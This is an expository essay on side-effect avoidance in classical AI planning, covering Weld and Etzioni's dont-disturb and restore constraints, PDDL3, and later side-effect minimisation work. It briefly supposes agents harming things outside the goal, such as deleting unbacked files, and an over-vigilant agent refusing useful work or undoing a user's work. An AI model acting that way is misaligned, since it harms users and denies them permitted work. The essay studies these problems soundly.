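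Both plans achieve their goals, so UCPOP would accept either as a solution. The paper's title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, which takes priority over the law that it must obey orders. Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint, dont-disturb and restore, to illustrate the technical issues. They did not try to define harm in full or claim that these constraints were the right way to formalize Asimov's law.

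They also explained why they did not use something more expressive:

| Alternative | Objection |
|---|---|
| Give the planner a measure of how good each state is | It then has to find the best plan, and in the worst case it examines all of them |
| Make the planner prove in a logic of time that each action is harmless | The proofs take too much computation |
| Use a planner that accepts goals about periods of time | The existing ones seemed too slow |
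| Build a reactive agent whose responses are safe by design | Its designers would have to redo the work for each goal, and for each user with a different idea of harm |

### Measuring harm from the starting state

The constraint dont-disturb(C) forbids the planner to make the sentence C false. Any variables in C stand for all objects. The rule about backups is

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

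where ∨ means "or". For every f, either f is on tape or f still exists as a file. Replacing each variable with a particular object gives an instance of C. If s₀ is the starting state and sⱼ is the state after step j, a sequence of n steps satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every instance C′ and every j from 1 to n,

if C′ is true in s₀, then C′ is true in sⱼ.

A partial-order plan satisfies the constraint if every sequence it allows does. The backup rule treats files differently depending on where they are at the start:

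| File at the start | Is its instance true? | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| On disk only | Yes | The planner may delete it only once it is on tape |
| On disk and on tape | Yes | The planner may delete it at once, but must then keep the tape copy |
| On neither | No | Nothing |

A simpler constraint would require C to be true throughout the plan. Weld and Etzioni show the difference with a rule that nobody else may read Gore's files, in a case where his .plan file is already readable. The simpler constraint is violated before the agent does anything. Under dont-disturb, the agent may not make any more files readable, but it does not have to protect .plan.

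Measuring from the starting state also guarantees that any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because the empty plan changes nothing and so satisfies them all. If the constraints instead required sentences to be true, they could conflict, and no program can decide in every case whether a set of first-order sentences is consistent.

Weld and Etzioni give as an extreme case dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". They say it forbids the agent to change whether P holds of any object. Under their definition, however, it forbids nothing, because no instance of a contradiction is true at the start. The two separate constraints dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)) together have the intended meaning, and the empty plan satisfies both.

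When the constraints conflict with the goal, the constraints take priority. If the softbot can reach 90 percent only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse.

### The violation test and four responses

To enforce the constraints, Weld and Etzioni adapted UCPOP's threat detection. Before the planner adds a step, it compares each of the step's effects E with each constraint C. The function violation(E, C) returns the condition under which E would make C false. If E makes P false and C is P ∨ Q, the function returns ¬Q, because C then fails only if Q is also false. It returns "false" if E can never violate C, and "true" if E always does.

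Demotion and promotion do not help here. A causal link covers only the time between two steps, so a threatening step can move outside it, but a dont-disturb constraint covers the whole plan. The planner has four other responses:

1. **Disavow.** If E is already true in the starting state, add the step.
2. **Confront.** If E is a conditional effect, add the negation of its condition to the step's preconditions, as UCPOP does for a threatened link.
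3. **Evade.** Make sure that the condition returned by the violation test is false after the step. The planner regresses the negation of that condition through the step to find what must be true beforehand.
4. **Refuse.** Leave the step out and backtrack.

In Weld and Etzioni's example, the softbot considers the command rm paper.tex to free space. The command has the effect ¬isa(paper.tex, file), and the violation test returns ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), so the deletion breaks the rule unless the file is on tape.

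| Response | Available? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | No | The file exists at the start |
| Confront | No | The command deletes the file unconditionally |
| Evade | Yes | The planner can archive the file first |
| Refuse | Yes | The planner can look for another way to free space |

In evasion, the planner adds a new precondition to the rm step. The file has to be on tape after the deletion, and deleting it from disk does not change what is on the tape, so the precondition is that the file is already on tape. The planner then adds a step that copies it there.

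Confrontation and evasion both add preconditions, but confrontation prevents the harmful effect, while evasion lets it happen and keeps the constraint true in another way. Confrontation applies to the example in which UCPOP would take the briefcase to the office with the house keys inside. Under dont-disturb(keys at home), the violation test would flag the move. Moving the briefcase moves the keys only if they are in it, so the planner could require them to be out of it and add a step that removes them.

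The disavowal rule can fail when a constraint contains "or". Suppose the user also wants a blank tape. The planner archives paper.tex, deletes it from disk, and then considers erasing the tape. Erasing has the effect ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), which was true at the start because nobody had archived the file yet, so the rule lets the planner disavow this effect. The file is then on neither disk nor tape, although it was on disk at the start, so the plan violates the formal definition. Disavowal is safe for a constraint on a single fact, because if an effect contradicting that fact was true at the start, the fact was already false. For constraints with "or", the planner would have to check that the whole constraint instance was false at the start.

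### What safety costs

Each test is quick, taking time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of facts that the step's effect changes and c is the number of facts in the constraint. For rm paper.tex and the backup rule, e is 1 and c is 2. Disavowal takes time proportional to the size of the starting state, and confrontation takes time proportional to the size of the condition it negates. Evasion takes one regression, and refusal takes constant time.

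The effect on the number of partial plans is harder to estimate. Refusal removes alternatives, which can speed up the search, but it can also remove the short plans, so that the planner must search much deeper or never stops. Confrontation and evasion leave the number of alternatives unchanged but can add goals. Weld and Etzioni report no experiments on this.

If a step deletes a file that the planner has not chosen yet, the violation test may return a condition stricter than necessary. The planner may then miss some safe plans, though every plan it returns is still safe. Weld and Etzioni believed that avoiding this strictness would make the test take exponential time in the worst case.

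### restore: putting things back

The robot has to park its steamroller on the highway to fill the hole, so a dont-disturb constraint on the road would prevent the repair. What matters is that the road is clear when the robot has finished. The restore constraint expresses this. A sequence of n steps with goal G satisfies restore(C) if, for every instance C′,

if C′ is true in s₀, then C′ is true in sₙ or G implies ¬C′.

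A restore constraint applies only to the final state and yields to the goal. Weld and Etzioni therefore rank dont-disturb constraints above the goal and restore constraints below it. Their example, restore(compressed(f)), requires an agent that uncompresses files to work on them to compress them again. The agent does not have to compress files that were uncompressed when it received the request, because restore, like dont-disturb, is judged against the starting state.

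The blocks world shows how the two constraints differ. Take the starting position of the Sussman anomaly, with C on A:

| Goal | No constraint | restore(on(C, A)) | dont-disturb(on(C, A)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| on(A, B) | C to the table, A onto B | C to the table, A onto B, C onto A | No plan, because A cannot move with C on it |
| on(A, B) and on(B, C) | C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | The same three moves | No plan |

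With the second goal, C is at the bottom of the tower and cannot also be on top of A, so the planner stops trying to put it back there. The formal definition does not quite cover this case, because it allows the planner to leave C off A only if the goal logically implies that C is not on A. The two goal facts imply this only when combined with a rule about how blocks stack, and Weld and Etzioni exclude general rules about the world from their notation. The three-move plan therefore strictly violates the constraint, although their method would still return it.

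### Tidying up in two phases

A planner can satisfy restore constraints by adding cleanup goals. Weld and Etzioni divide the work into two phases. In the first, the planner ignores tidiness and finds a safe plan for the goal. In the second, it goes through the steps of that plan and applies the violation test to each effect and each restore constraint. When an effect makes an instance false, the planner checks the starting state:

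- If the instance was false at the start, the planner does nothing.
- If it was true at the start, it becomes a new goal.
- If the effect applies to many objects at once, each instance that was true at the start becomes a goal.

The planner then extends the plan to achieve these goals. For example, to print a compressed file, it first plans to uncompress and print the file, then adds a step that compresses it again. A partial-order planner suits this method because it can insert new steps anywhere in the existing plan.

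Cleanup steps can also make a mess. In the paper's example, wiping a countertop drops crumbs on a clean floor. The planner therefore also tests every step it adds in the second phase. It can either sweep the floor afterwards, which is Chapman's white knight, or catch the crumbs as they fall, which is confrontation. If it runs out of ways to achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and goes on to the next.

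This method can fail to find a tidy plan even when one exists. Suppose a robot must enter a locked room and can either fetch the key or break a window, and the only constraint is restore(intact(x)). If the planner chooses to break the window in the first phase, no later step can mend it, so the second phase drops the cleanup goal, although fetching the key would have left everything intact. The planner could go back and change its first-phase choices, but it might then have to search every way of reaching the goal.

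Weld and Etzioni write that the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, such as searching through old mail files and compressing them again. They give two reasons. Most actions in such domains are reversible, and people often arrange their surroundings to make tidying easy, for example by installing a dishwasher. They also conjecture that cleanup goals are usually trivially serializable, so the planner can take them in any order. If both reasons hold, the extra work grows in proportion to the length of the original plan.

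If a cleanup goal is impossible, the planner may search forever for a way to achieve it. The rule for dropping goals does not help, because it applies only once the planner has run out of options. But the planner already has a safe plan from the first phase, so a time limit on the second phase would be enough to get an answer.

### The limits they admit

The method relies on the same assumptions as UCPOP, including that the planner has complete knowledge and that only the plan changes the world. If another user erases the backup tape just after the softbot deletes the original file, the file is lost even though the plan met the definition of safety. Weld and Etzioni call weakening these assumptions the most important open question.

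The constraints are also all-or-nothing, which does not suit resources. Most jobs use something up, and the aim is to limit how much. As Weld and Etzioni put it, "To make an omelet, you have to break some eggs." A dont-disturb constraint on eggs would forbid the omelet, and a restore constraint would either send the agent out to buy more or have no effect. They suggested a third constraint, min-consume, which would require the agent to use as little of a resource as possible. To satisfy it, however, the agent might have to compare every plan that achieves the goal, and they had chosen their constraints to avoid that kind of search.

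Asimov's law also forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction. The two constraints cover only what the agent does itself. An agent that also stops people from harming themselves would be "vigilant", in their term, and they point out that a program asking "Do you really want to delete all your files?" already shows a primitive form of vigilance. They considered adding an argument to each constraint to say whose actions it covers, such as the agent itself, a user called Sam, or everyone. They saw several problems with this:

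- The agent does not know what Sam is trying to do, so it might undo his work.
- It cannot easily tell when he has finished, and might tidy up while he is still busy.
- Users would probably find it extremely annoying.
- Without complete information, it might spend all its time looking for dangers and refuse useful work.

### Wilensky, Luria and Hammond

Weld and Etzioni trace dont-disturb to work on "goal conflict" by Robert Wilensky and, more extensively, Marc Luria. In *A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations*, Wilensky (1981) observes that most planning systems do not address where their goals come from. His planner, PANDORA, infers some of its goals instead of receiving all of them from a user. It simulates a plan before carrying it out, and if the simulation leads to a state that the planner rates as undesirable, avoiding that state becomes a new goal.

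In his main example, John is about to fetch the newspaper when he notices that it is raining. Nobody has told him to stay dry, but simulating the trip shows that he would get wet, which creates a conflict between having the paper and staying dry. John can wear a raincoat, send the dog, or listen to the news on the radio. If none of these works, he compares what the two goals are worth to him. He may go out and get soaked, stay in without the paper, or run so as to get less wet. Dont-disturb cannot represent this last, partial solution because it doesn't distinguish degrees of violation. John presumably doesn't care whether the dog gets wet, so a planner would try to keep the dog dry only if somebody had listed that among its concerns.

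Luria (1987) describes a planner called KIP that uses "concerns" to detect where a plan might fail because a condition is not met or because goals conflict. KIP passes the plan and these possible failures to the part of the system that composes the reply, so that the reply can warn the user about them. The user then decides what to do, whereas in Weld and Etzioni's method the planner changes the plan.

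For restore, Weld and Etzioni credit a brief discussion of "clean up plans" by Kristian Hammond, Timothy Converse and Joshua Grass in work on how agents keep their environments stable. They list three advances over all three: a precise definition that covers both constraints, a way of adding them to standard planners, and an analysis of the extra computation they require.

### Preferences in PDDL3

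By 2006, PDDL, the language of the international planning competitions, could express both kinds of condition. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added operators for conditions on the whole course of a plan. For example, *always* requires a condition to hold in every state, and *at end* requires it only in the last one. Their examples include a fragile block that must never have anything on top of it, and trucks that should finish clean and back where they started. They also let a domain include constraints that apply to all its problems, such as safety conditions or legal requirements.

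The operator *always* differs from dont-disturb because *always* also applies to the starting state. Suppose A is the fragile block in the Sussman anomaly. C is already on A at the start, so "A is always clear" rules out every plan. Under dont-disturb(clear(A)), the planner can still find a plan, since A was not clear at the start. But for the same reason, the constraint does not stop the planner from putting another block on A after moving C away.

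PDDL3 also lets the user mark a condition as a preference. A plan may violate a preference, but each violation adds a penalty, and the planner looks for the plan with the lowest total. Gerevini and Long give an example with three preferences whose penalties are 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the second and third has a total of 6, so it is better than one that violates the first and third, which has a total of 11. The total can also include fuel use, so a user can specify how much fuel it is worth using to satisfy a preference. Users can also choose how violations are counted. A single preference that all tourists visit Paris is violated once however many of them miss it, whereas separate preferences for each tourist count one violation for each who does.

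With weights, the planner has to look for a minimum-weight plan, an optimization that Weld and Etzioni wanted to avoid. Conditions that the plan must never violate do not need weights, and some planners handle them separately. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, study a single formula that must stay false throughout the plan. Their planner learns during the search which states lead unavoidably to a violation, so it can abandon them before the violation occurs. In a large experiment, their techniques often did better than discarding a state only once the formula became true in it.

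### Planning for the fewest side effects

All of these methods require somebody to name the conditions worth protecting. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues treat every fact in the model as a candidate for protection. They call incomplete goals "an overlooked topic in the classical planning literature" and do not cite Weld and Etzioni's paper.

Their simplest method looks for a plan that achieves the goal and leaves as few other facts as possible different from the starting state. In the blocks example with the goal on(A, B), the two-move plan changes five other facts:

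- C is no longer on A.
- C is on the table.
- A is clear.
- A is no longer on the table.
- B is no longer clear.

Putting C back on A reduces the number to two, because any plan that reaches the goal takes A off the table and puts it on B. The planner therefore adds the third move without needing a restore constraint.

To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues translate the problem into an ordinary planning problem with action costs. Once the planner has reached the goal, it must account for every other fact with a bookkeeping action, which costs 0 if the fact has its original value and 1 if it does not. The lowest-cost plan therefore changes the fewest facts. Because the planner compares complete plans, it cannot get stuck with a broken window as the two-phase method can, but it has to solve an optimization problem.

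Counting changed facts treats a moved chair and a broken vase alike, so they also measured harm by what other agents can no longer do. In their example, a robot truck has to drive to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells. A goal counts as blocked if the animal could reach it at the start but cannot reach it after the truck carries out its plan. A route counts as blocked if the animal can no longer reach its goal by the path it had planned, even if another path exists.

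| What the planner minimizes | Other facts changed | Goals blocked | Routes blocked | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary planning) | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 seconds |
| Changed facts | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 seconds |
| Blocked routes | | | 1 | 6.5 seconds |
| Blocked goals | | 1 | | 38.0 seconds |

Changing fewer facts did not help the animals here. In a problem about painting floor tiles, the plan with the fewest changes altered two other facts instead of six, but it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left achievable. In a storage problem, changing fewer facts reduced the number of blocked goals from two to none. The dozen test problems, two of them larger copies of another, are too few to tell much about how often each outcome occurs. On all of them, avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning.

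The planner needs a list of the goals that other agents might have, which the researchers wrote by hand for these tests. Klassen and colleagues point out that protecting the goals on the list could disrupt goals that are not on it. A robot also needs to do more than preserve its own options, because a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf can still reach it when shorter agents cannot. Their method considers only what others can do immediately after the plan ends and does not cover agents who act at the same time.

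In a position paper from the same year, *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) propose that planning researchers develop safety benchmarks, as reinforcement learning researchers had done. They also suggest that the program monitoring a plan's execution track side effects as well as check whether the goal is still reachable. PLANEX, which monitored Shakey's plans in 1972, checked only the facts that the rest of the plan needed. Another option they discuss is asking people. Shun Zhang and his colleagues had built a planner that asks users which features of the world it may safely change. Other researchers had their planner offer varied plans, which would let users reject one because of an effect that the model leaves out.

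A more recent approach changes the planning problem instead of the planner. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) uses STRIPS-style actions with costs, and its subtitle describes detecting and repairing flaws in planning tasks by turning them unsolvable. Unsolvability can also express the backup rule. If no plan can achieve the goal "paper.tex is on neither disk nor tape", then no plan for any other goal can lose the file, and the planner needs no violation test. Making that goal unreachable means changing the actions. The rm action would need a precondition that a tape copy exists, and the action that erases the tape would need a precondition too, since it could otherwise run after rm.

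## Why the planners protected only what their own plans needed

Protecting conditions outside the goal required little new technique. HACKER kept a list of protected facts in 1973, and the violation test of 1994 is a variation on UCPOP's check for threats. Weld and Etzioni (1994) even remark in *The First Law of Robotics* that "safe planning can be formulated as a standard planning problem". A missing technique therefore does not explain why the planners from STRIPS to UCPOP left such conditions unprotected.

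### A block outside the goal

In a version of the Sussman anomaly with a fourth block, D, C is on A, and A, B and D are on the table. The goal is still on(A, B) and on(B, C). Someone wants the top of D to stay clear so she can use it later, but she hasn't told the planner.

C has to come off A, and there are now two good places for it:

| | C to the table | C onto D |
|---|---|---|
| Later moves | B onto C, A onto B | B onto C, A onto B |
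| Stacks at the end | A on B on C; D by itself | A on B on C on D |
| Causal links in UCPOP | 10 | 11 |
| Threats, all repaired by promotion | 2 | 2 |
| Is D clear at the end? | Yes | No |

Both plans take three moves, which is the minimum. The table plan has the same ten links as in the three-block puzzle, and none of them involves D. The other plan has an eleventh, from the start to "C onto D", because D must be clear before C can go on top of it. So only this plan protects clear(D), and it does so only until the move begins. The move then deletes clear(D), which does not count as a threat because a step cannot threaten its own precondition.

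D is a possible place for C only because it is clear. In NONLIN's description of the blocks world, Tate lets a block that is in the way move to the table or to any other block that is already clear, and NONLIN never adds steps to make room for it.

None of the planners would object to the second plan:

| Planner | Where C may go | Why it accepts D |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS | Anywhere that leaves A clear | It checks only the goal and the preconditions of actions |
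| HACKER | Any place except A where C fits | clear(D) is not on its list of protected facts |
| WARPLAN | Anywhere that leaves A clear and deletes no protected fact | It protects clear(D) only up to C's move |
| NOAH | A placeholder, until one object is the clear choice | The table and D both fit |
| NONLIN | The table or any other clear block | The range of clear(D) ends at C's move |
| TWEAK | Anywhere that leaves A clear | It tests clear(D) only as a precondition of C's move |
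| SNLP, UCPOP | Anywhere that leaves A clear | The link for clear(D) ends at C's move |
| HSP | The position with the lowest estimate | Either place leaves an estimate of two more moves |

Some of the planners would probably leave D clear by luck. In Chapman's step templates for TWEAK, moving a block onto another block has three preconditions and moving it onto the table has two, because the table always has room. The plan that uses D needs one more change to complete, so TWEAK's breadth-first search should reach the table plan first. If the table were wet and the person wanted C kept off it, the same search would pick the wrong plan.

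NOAH protected more than its plans needed. When it added a step to prepare for another, it kept every effect of the added step true until the later step. This would not help here. If NOAH put C on D so that A could move, it would keep C on D until A had moved, so the extra protection would preserve the obstruction.

The later methods do separate the two plans. Under dont-disturb(clear(D)), the violation test flags "C onto D" because the step unconditionally deletes clear(D). Nothing can compensate for that deletion, so the planner rejects the step and puts C on the table. The method of Klassen and colleagues, which minimizes changed facts, also selects the table plan. Apart from the two goal facts, that plan changes seven facts and the other changes eight.

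### What counted as success

In Chapman's definition, a plan solves a problem if it can run from the starting state and the problem's final situation is "a correct partial description of the world after execution". Four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways, and three of these contain the tower of A on B on C, with D beside it, on top of it or underneath it. Because the description is only partial, an executable plan that ends in any of the three solves the problem of building the tower.

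Partial goals are useful because the user would otherwise have to decide where every block should end up, including the ones she doesn't care about. But a goal that omits D looks the same whether she is indifferent to D or forgot to mention it.

Chapman states the definition. We can fairly safely infer that it kept researchers from looking at side effects, because they measured their programs against it. A proof that a planner is sound shows that its plans make the goal true, whatever happens to D. Research on better plans did not address side effects either. Weld and Etzioni reviewed the work on "plan quality" and found that most of it was about making one action serve several goals, so that plans would be shorter or cheaper. Both plans for the tower have three moves, so counting moves does not distinguish them.

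### Nobody else in the model

UCPOP's proofs assume that only the planned actions change anything. Pryor and Collins attribute the same assumption to all "classical" planners, among which they count STRIPS, HACKER, NOAH, TWEAK and SNLP. They give the example of assuming that nobody else will take the car and empty its tank. They call such assumptions an idealization that is meant to simplify planning and that also lets researchers prove things about their algorithms.

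Researchers knew about this limit early. In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) wrote that work so far had centred on plans for "single robots to achieve single goals in static environments" and discussed ways to relax these restrictions.

The assumption cannot be the whole explanation, though. It rules out other people acting while the plan runs, but they may still care about the result. The person who wants D clear can do nothing until the plan is over. Weld and Etzioni kept the assumption and still defined dont-disturb.

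More plausibly, the assumption left out the steps in which other people's needs would have appeared, though this too is an inference. A causal link needs a consumer, a step that uses the protected condition. If the person's later use of D were itself a step, say "E onto D", the planner would need clear(D) for that step and could not leave C there. NONLIN came closest to this. Its house-building networks contained the jobs of several trades, each with its own conditions, so the program kept the electrician's work from undoing what the plasterer needed. But it protected nothing for people outside the project, such as a neighbour who needed the driveway, because they had no jobs in the network.

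Pryor and Collins's own planner, Cassandra, shows how long the pattern lasted. It allows for uncertain starting conditions and outcomes, but it still assumes that all change comes from the planner's own actions. Cassandra labels each step with the circumstances in which it helps achieve the goal and those in which it would prevent the goal. In one example, the goal is a coin lying heads up, and the plan starts by tossing it. If the coin lands tails up, the agent turns it over. If it lands heads up, a negative label rules out that step, since turning the coin would undo the goal. Cassandra has no label for a step that would harm something other than the goal.

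### A tool for finding bugs

Sussman (1973), in *Progress Report*, describes protection as "a mechanism for catching bugs of interaction between subgoals". His code fits that description, because only HACKER's own subgoals go on the list of protected facts.

PUTON enforces a protection wherever it came from, so the mechanism itself did not require HACKER to protect only what its own plans needed. If someone had put "D has a clear top" on the list before asking for the tower, moving C onto D would have caused a protection violation, and HACKER would have had to find another place for C. Sussman describes no way for a user to do that. Under his rule that an unprotected block is clutter, the lack of a protection even counts as proof that nobody has a reason for the block to be there.

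Chapman places the difficulty of planning for conjunctive goals in "interactions between the means of achieving the individual goals", and he says the wish for a clean solution to the Sussman anomaly drove four years of rapid progress after HACKER. The choice of puzzle probably mattered, because all three blocks in the anomaly belong to the goal, so a plan for it has no other blocks to disturb. A researcher could study the example for years without meeting a side effect that anyone would mind, since that would take a fourth block.

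Side effects in the blocks world are also easy to reverse. In the applications closest to real work, a person usually read the plan before acting on it and could object to a step. NOAH's plans were meant to become advice to an apprentice. NONLIN's networks went to people who run projects, and Tate planned to try the program next on the maintenance of power-station generators. Shakey did carry out its own plans, but it pushed boxes around a laboratory. A softbot also issues its own commands, and Weld and Etzioni say they raised the subject when they did because researchers were about to release such agents into "environments where they can do some real damage".

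### What a protected fact costs

Two of the papers say that protecting more could make planning harder. Tate made NONLIN ignore unimportant effects because protecting them could keep NOAH from finding a solution. Weld and Etzioni say that they restricted the content and form of the agent's "theory of injury" to keep reasoning about harm tractable. Sussman's progress report does not mention such difficulties as a reason for protecting only subgoals.

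In the example, protecting D takes little work. The planner adds one link, from the start to the finish, and compares each new step with it. The link also rules out "C onto D", which leaves fewer plans to search. Protecting everything would take much more work, because n blocks give n² + n facts of the form on(X, Y) or clear(X), which is 20 for four blocks and 110 for ten. This extra work is a good reason not to protect everything, but it hardly explains why the planners protected nothing outside the plan.

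### Why a planner cannot protect everything

If the planner protects all seven facts that are true at the start, it can accept only the empty plan, because moving any block deletes the fact that gives its position. The goal itself also conflicts with this protection, since clear(C) is false whenever on(B, C) is true.

A natural repair is to exempt the facts that cannot survive the goal:

| True at the start | Can it still be true once the tower stands? |
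|---|---|
| on(C, A) | No, because A is above C |
| on(A, table) | No, because A is on B |
| on(B, table) | No, because B is on C |
| clear(B) | No, because A is on B |
| clear(C) | No, because B is on C |
| on(D, table) | Yes |
| clear(D) | Yes |

With the last two facts protected, C has to go to the table, which is correct and requires no mention of D. But the rule has two weaknesses.

To fill in the table, the planner needs rules stating that a block cannot be in two places and that two blocks cannot each be above the other. STRIPS-style notation has no way to state such general rules, and Weld and Etzioni exclude them too. Without them, the planner would have to solve a separate planning problem for every fact to determine whether some plan achieves the goal and keeps that fact true.

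The other weakness would remain even if answering those questions took no computation. Facts that can each survive alone may not be able to survive together. Suppose the table has room for only three stacks, and the only goal is clear(A). C can go onto B or onto D. Throughout the plan, the first choice keeps clear(D) true and the second keeps clear(B) true, but no plan does both. A planner that protected every fact that could survive alone would find no plan. Someone has to specify which fact matters more, because each plan makes one of them false and counting the losses gives a tie.

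### Leaving it to the goal

The designers of these planners could fairly reply that a user who cares about D can say so. If she adds clear(D) to the goal, UCPOP can link that fact from the start to the finish, which rules out "C onto D". Penberthy and Weld's briefcase problem works this way, since its goal includes keeping the paycheck at home.

The defence has a gap, because a goal in this notation describes only the final state. UCPOP could also supply clear(D) from a later step and return this plan:

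1. C onto D
2. C to the table
3. B onto C
4. A onto B

D ends up clear, but C sat on it for part of the plan. A search that prefers short plans would find the three-move plan first, so the gap does no harm here. In other problems, the shorter plan is the one that undoes a condition and restores it later. Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a house and can save time by cutting through a nursery where a baby is asleep. If the goal includes "the nursery door is shut", a plan that opens the door, goes through and shuts it again is a solution.

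A user can close this gap by adding a fact that records history. The fact "D has never been covered" is true at the start, every action that places a block on D deletes it, and no action adds it. If the goal includes this fact, only the start can supply it, so its link runs through the whole plan and the four-move version fails. Weld and Etzioni say a safety condition can be turned into an ordinary planning problem, and this is one way to do it. Whoever describes the actions has to add such a fact for every condition that must never lapse, even briefly.

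A goal also differs from a dont-disturb constraint when the fact is initially false. If another block, E, is on D when the user makes her request, adding clear(D) to the goal tells the planner to take E off, even though she wanted it to leave D alone. To avoid this, she would have to inspect the state before each request and list only the facts that already hold. A dont-disturb constraint applies only to those facts, so she doesn't need to check, and this is the strongest argument for giving it a separate notation.

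The user still has to foresee what the goal should mention. Someone who asks for the tower has to think of D, and someone who wants a pothole filled has to think of the steamroller, the tar and the oil. The list has no natural end, because it depends on what the planner might do, and the user wanted a planner so that she would not have to work that out. Dont-disturb and restore have the same problem, since somebody has to write those constraints too. They help because one constraint can cover all objects and all later requests, whereas a goal serves one request at a time.

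These notations also cannot protect anything that the model leaves out. Chapman admits that TWEAK's notation is too restrictive to represent most domains. If C scratches the paint on D and no fact in the model is about paint, the planner cannot detect the scratch, and a longer goal would not change that.

### Whether "only" is fair

On their own, these programs protected only conditions tied to their goals or plans. HACKER's list, WARPLAN's protected set, NONLIN's ranges and the causal links of SNLP and UCPOP all start from a goal or a precondition. NOAH protected more, but the extra conditions were effects of its own steps. The programs would protect anything the user wrote into the goal, including paychecks, but they never added to the goal themselves.

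Not all planning research was limited to protecting what a plan needed. Drew McDermott's planner NASL, described in 1978, distinguished tasks that stand by themselves from "policies", which constrain how the program carries out other tasks. Wilensky's PANDORA and Luria's KIP dealt with concerns that nobody had stated as goals. In 1989 Mark Drummond worked with behavioural constraints, which Weld and Etzioni describe as requiring the agent to make a condition true over a period of time. Outside planning, Nancy Leveson surveyed software safety in 1986, and Weld and Etzioni list the relation between software safety and the safety of agents among their open questions.

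PANDORA is the strongest exception to the "only" in this section's title, since it could adopt staying dry as a goal without being told to. But it did so because it rated getting wet as undesirable, and presumably someone had to give it that rating. For it to protect block D's clear top in the same way, that person would have had to know that the clear top mattered to someone.
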